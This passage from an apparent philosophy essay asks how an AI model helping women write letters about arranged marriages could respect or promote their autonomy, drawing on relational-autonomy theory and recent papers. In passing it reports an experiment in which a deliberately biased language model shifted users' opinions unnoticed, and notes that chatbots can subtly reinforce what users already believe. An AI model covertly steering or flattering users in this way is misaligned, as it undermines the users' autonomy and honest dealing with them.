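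Silence is just as hard to interpret. Lee retells the case of Betty, a patient who refused skin-graft surgery that might have saved her life and rejected the demand to explain herself. Westlund thinks Betty wasn't governing herself, because her opposition to authority controlled her. Lee is less willing to insist on reasons, partly because socially vulnerable people may be more likely to feel threatened by such demands. So Devi's one-line answer could mean that she defers to her parents completely, or only that she doesn't want to discuss her family with a chatbot.

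By Westlund's own standard, Devi may not owe the assistant a reply. Lee explains that, for Westlund, a challenge is legitimate only if the relationship between the two people makes clear why the critic cares what the other person does, and only if the critic's reason for caring could be expected to matter to that person. An aunt easily meets this standard. It is much less clear why Devi's reasons should matter to an assistant, or why she should care if they did.

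The assistant's role may give it some standing. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that how a chatbot should behave depends on its role. If a lonely user confides in a maths tutor, the tutor can reasonably change the subject, but a wellness app would be wrong to do so. A woman who only wants a letter is using the assistant as a secretary, and a secretary has no business asking why she is getting married. If she wants help accepting a marriage, she is treating the assistant as a confidant, who may gently ask what makes it hard to accept. The paper also points out that the company behind an AI system shapes the relationship, so a woman who answers such a question is partly dealing with a business.

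Asking also changes the situation the assistant is trying to understand. If it asks Devi whether she could refuse, she may consider refusing for the first time. She might be grateful for that, or she might spend the weeks before her wedding worrying about a decision she had been happy to leave to others. The same question may remind Salma of something she can't change.

### Working through the decision

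Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that relationships with machines can support a person's autonomy, especially when the people around her don't. Their example is a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion. She can't discuss it with her family or most of her friends, but a chatbot could help her reflect on what she wants, plan her finances and find out about clinics.

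They explain this kind of support with a table from decision theory, which lists a person's options, the ways things might turn out and how much she would value each result. An assistant can help her fill in the table, for example by correcting a mistaken idea of the risks. In their view, this supports her autonomy if the table then represents her own values and beliefs more accurately, but not if the assistant removes options she had or uses incentives to change how good they are.

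Rina and Salma might fill in their tables like this, scoring each result out of ten:

| | If the marriage would go well | If it would go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 8 | 2 |
| Refuse (Rina) | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse (Salma) | 1 | 1 |

If each thinks the marriage has a 70 percent chance of going well, accepting is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, so both should accept. But Rina should refuse if she comes to think the chance is below 50 percent, so she has a reason to learn more about the man. Nothing Salma learned about him could change her answer, because even a bad marriage scores higher for her than refusing. Even if an assistant helped her reason perfectly, she would still have no real choice. If an aunt offered to take her in, and this raised the score for refusing to 4, Salma would also have a reason to learn more about him.

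So this method is most useful to someone in Rina's position. Devi's case shows another weakness. If she rated each result as her parents would, her table would look just as orderly as Rina's, and nothing in it would show that the values were theirs and not hers.

The example of the pregnant woman is also easier than any of these three, because she already leans towards the option that her community condemns. The chatbot supports her wish against social pressure. Salma asks for help in complying with such pressure, so an assistant that tried to protect her from her family would begin by doubting her request. Kempt and colleagues hope that a machine could be a less biased influence than an oppressive community, but admit that they are being optimistic about bias in algorithms. The models' advice on marriage leans towards individualism, so Salma's assistant might well be biased too.

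They conclude that machines shouldn't replace human relationships. They argue that a chatbot has no real conception of the user as a person and that nobody can sensibly blame it for bad advice. It can still help her talk to other people. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) describes a chatbot for couples that helps each partner open up to the other rather than acting as a companion. The letter could work similarly, particularly if it says something Devi or Salma has never told her parents.

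This advice is hardest to follow when a woman has nobody else. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a user who feared losing her boyfriend told a chatbot she was sad to be talking to an AI because she felt she had no one else to turn to. She also suggested dating a chatbot after discussing a real relationship with it. If Salma refused the match and her parents cut her off, she might come to rely on an assistant in a similar way. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which concerns teenagers and companion chatbots, warns that a company's control over the service can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. Salma would then be free of her parents' control but dependent on a company that could change or withdraw the assistant at any time.

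### Depending on people and having the say

In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analysed 90 papers on the social side of technology for disabled people. The papers often treated autonomy as managing without help, although many disabled people wanted help on their own terms. In one study, a smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous reduced their parents' involvement even when the children wanted their parents involved.

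Jang and colleagues therefore ask whether a person acts alone or with others, and separately whether other people recognise her authority to set the terms. They call this authority "relational sovereignty", and it includes deciding what counts as success. On their account, a person who lacks it is dependent in the sense that matters, even if she does everything for herself.

This account explains Rina and Salma's situations well. Both rely on their parents to find a husband, but Rina can take the decision back and Salma can't. It also explains why leaving home wouldn't automatically make Salma more autonomous. If she refused and her parents threw her out, she would be living alone on terms they had set. An adviser who encouraged her to be independent might count that as progress, but Jang and colleagues would not.

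Devi is harder to place. She may have delegated the decision to her parents and be able to take it back at any time, or she may never have had it. Which is true depends on what her parents would do if she objected, and if she never has, she may not know. Jang and colleagues could reply that sovereignty includes the authority to set one's own goals, so if she counts obeying her parents as success, others should respect that. But they also think she must be able to revise her goals and refuse other people's terms. Parents who believe that marriage isn't a daughter's decision would reject that requirement, just as they would reject Oshana's.

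The matrix comes from research on disability. Disabled people had often complained that clinicians, insurers and designers made the decisions, so they usually wanted more say. The papers don't cover a daughter who would rather her parents decided. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research came from institutions in richer countries, and that sovereignty means different things in different cultures.

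### Who writes the first draft

Even an assistant that asks no questions can influence her through the letter. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) write mainly about professionals who use AI to make decisions. They argue that using AI this way can harm two parts of autonomy, competence and authenticity. People may lose skills they no longer practise, and their values may change without their noticing.

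One experiment they describe is uncomfortably similar to the situation in the letter. People wrote posts about whether social media is good for society with help from a language model that researchers had biased towards one side. They were more likely than a control group to take that side, both in their posts and when asked their opinion afterwards. Only 10 percent detected the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 percent when it didn't.

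If an assistant writes Rina's letter, she may come to believe what it says. A draft that calls her overjoyed could make her more certain than she was, and one that carefully says she needs time could make her doubt a decision she was happy with. The effect may be smaller for a letter home than for an opinion piece, but the safest course is for her to write the first few sentences, as the sample reply suggested. This would probably also make the letter better, because her parents know how she writes and, as Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) note in *The Intercepted Self*, AI writing tends towards an average that rarely reflects the user's own position.

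Buijsman and colleagues call for "positive friction", small obstacles that make users stop and think. Asking a woman what she wants her parents to hear is one such obstacle, and it could fit both stances because people usually think before writing to their parents about something important. A pop-up asking whether she had considered refusing would also be friction, but it would favor one side unless women marrying for love saw it too.

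They also want AI systems to adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the mostly Western values in current models. This might keep an assistant from talking Rina out of a custom she likes. But an assistant that adapted to Devi would learn that she defers to her parents and become better at helping her do it. It would need some other way to find out whether she wanted that.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change of values is authentic only if the person can notice it. All three women asked for help in accepting something, so they want their feelings to change and would know what the assistant was trying to do. By this standard, an assistant that helped Rina look forward to her marriage wouldn't be manipulating her, but one that steered her towards doubt without telling her might be.

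### Recognition and criticism from a machine

Some relational accounts hold that a person needs others to recognise her authority over her own life. In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that this authority consists partly of powers that depend on such recognition. If Salma says no and her parents treat it as a passing mood, her refusal hasn't had the effect a refusal should have. An assistant can take her seriously, but it can't give her refusal that effect, because she wasn't refusing the assistant.

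The source of recognition also matters. Magee's *Geist in the Machine* (2026) explains Hegel's story of a master who wants recognition but remains unsatisfied because it comes only from a servant he doesn't recognise in return. A chatbot that tells every user that her opinion matters has a similar problem. Magee found that an AI tutor scored much higher when instructed to treat learners as autonomous subjects. But language models played the learners and judged the results, so the test shows that other models rated the replies as more respectful and can't show whether a student would feel recognised.

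An assistant can still help someone trust her own judgement. Devi might try out an opinion on an assistant because it won't be hurt or tell her mother, and then find it easier to voice the opinion at home. On a causally relational account, the assistant would then have supported her autonomy, as a good book might. If autonomy partly consists in being recognised by people with a say in her life, the assistant can help her win that recognition but can't provide it.

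There is also a difficulty with using an assistant as a critic. Machines like the questioner Christman imagined in his objection to Westlund now exist. If answering critics is only a way to think through one's values, an assistant could do the job well. But Westlund thinks a self-governing person feels that she owes others a suitable response to a legitimate challenge. Nobody owes a chatbot a response, and Devi can close the window, so she can practise comfortably with it but won't learn much about how answerable she is.

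Assistants may also be too agreeable to be very useful critics. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that chatbots help people explore their beliefs and moral dilemmas but can subtly reinforce what they already think. Devi could leave such a conversation better at defending her view that her parents decide. An aunt who disagreed with her would be harder to put off and could raise the disagreement again the following week.

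### Applying the test to Rina, Salma and Devi

The two stances differ little in Rina's case. On the minimal account she is already autonomous, so an assistant promoting her autonomy would do nothing more than one respecting her tradition. The same is true on an external-power account, unless it also requires that she be free to stay single. On the answerability account the stances differ over whether to ask why she is accepting, but she can easily answer or change the subject. They differ more on a content-based account, because the assistant has to decide whether her beliefs about unmarried women are oppressive, though she may see them as common sense.

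With Salma, both kinds of assistant could suggest asking someone her parents respect to request more time. If the parents agree, the choice may not arise. If they don't, the minimal account requires the assistant to judge whether their ultimatum is coercion or a family's ordinary way of insisting. On an external-power account, the assistant should help her find somewhere to live, even if she never uses it. Her parents' control depends on her having nowhere to go, so this help would weaken the arrangement she asked for help accepting. A religious teacher from her tradition might say that a bride's consent doesn't count under such a threat. Then respecting the tradition and respecting her parents would call for different advice, and the assistant would have to decide who speaks for the tradition.

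Devi's request is easy to answer on the minimal account. Both assistants would help her write the letter, though neither would have learned whether the choice was hers. On the answerability account, both can still start by asking what she would like her parents to know. If she says she is happy to leave the choice to them, both can put that in the letter. The assistant that respects her tradition would then ask when she wants to send it, while the one that promotes her autonomy would ask why she is happy to leave the choice to her parents.
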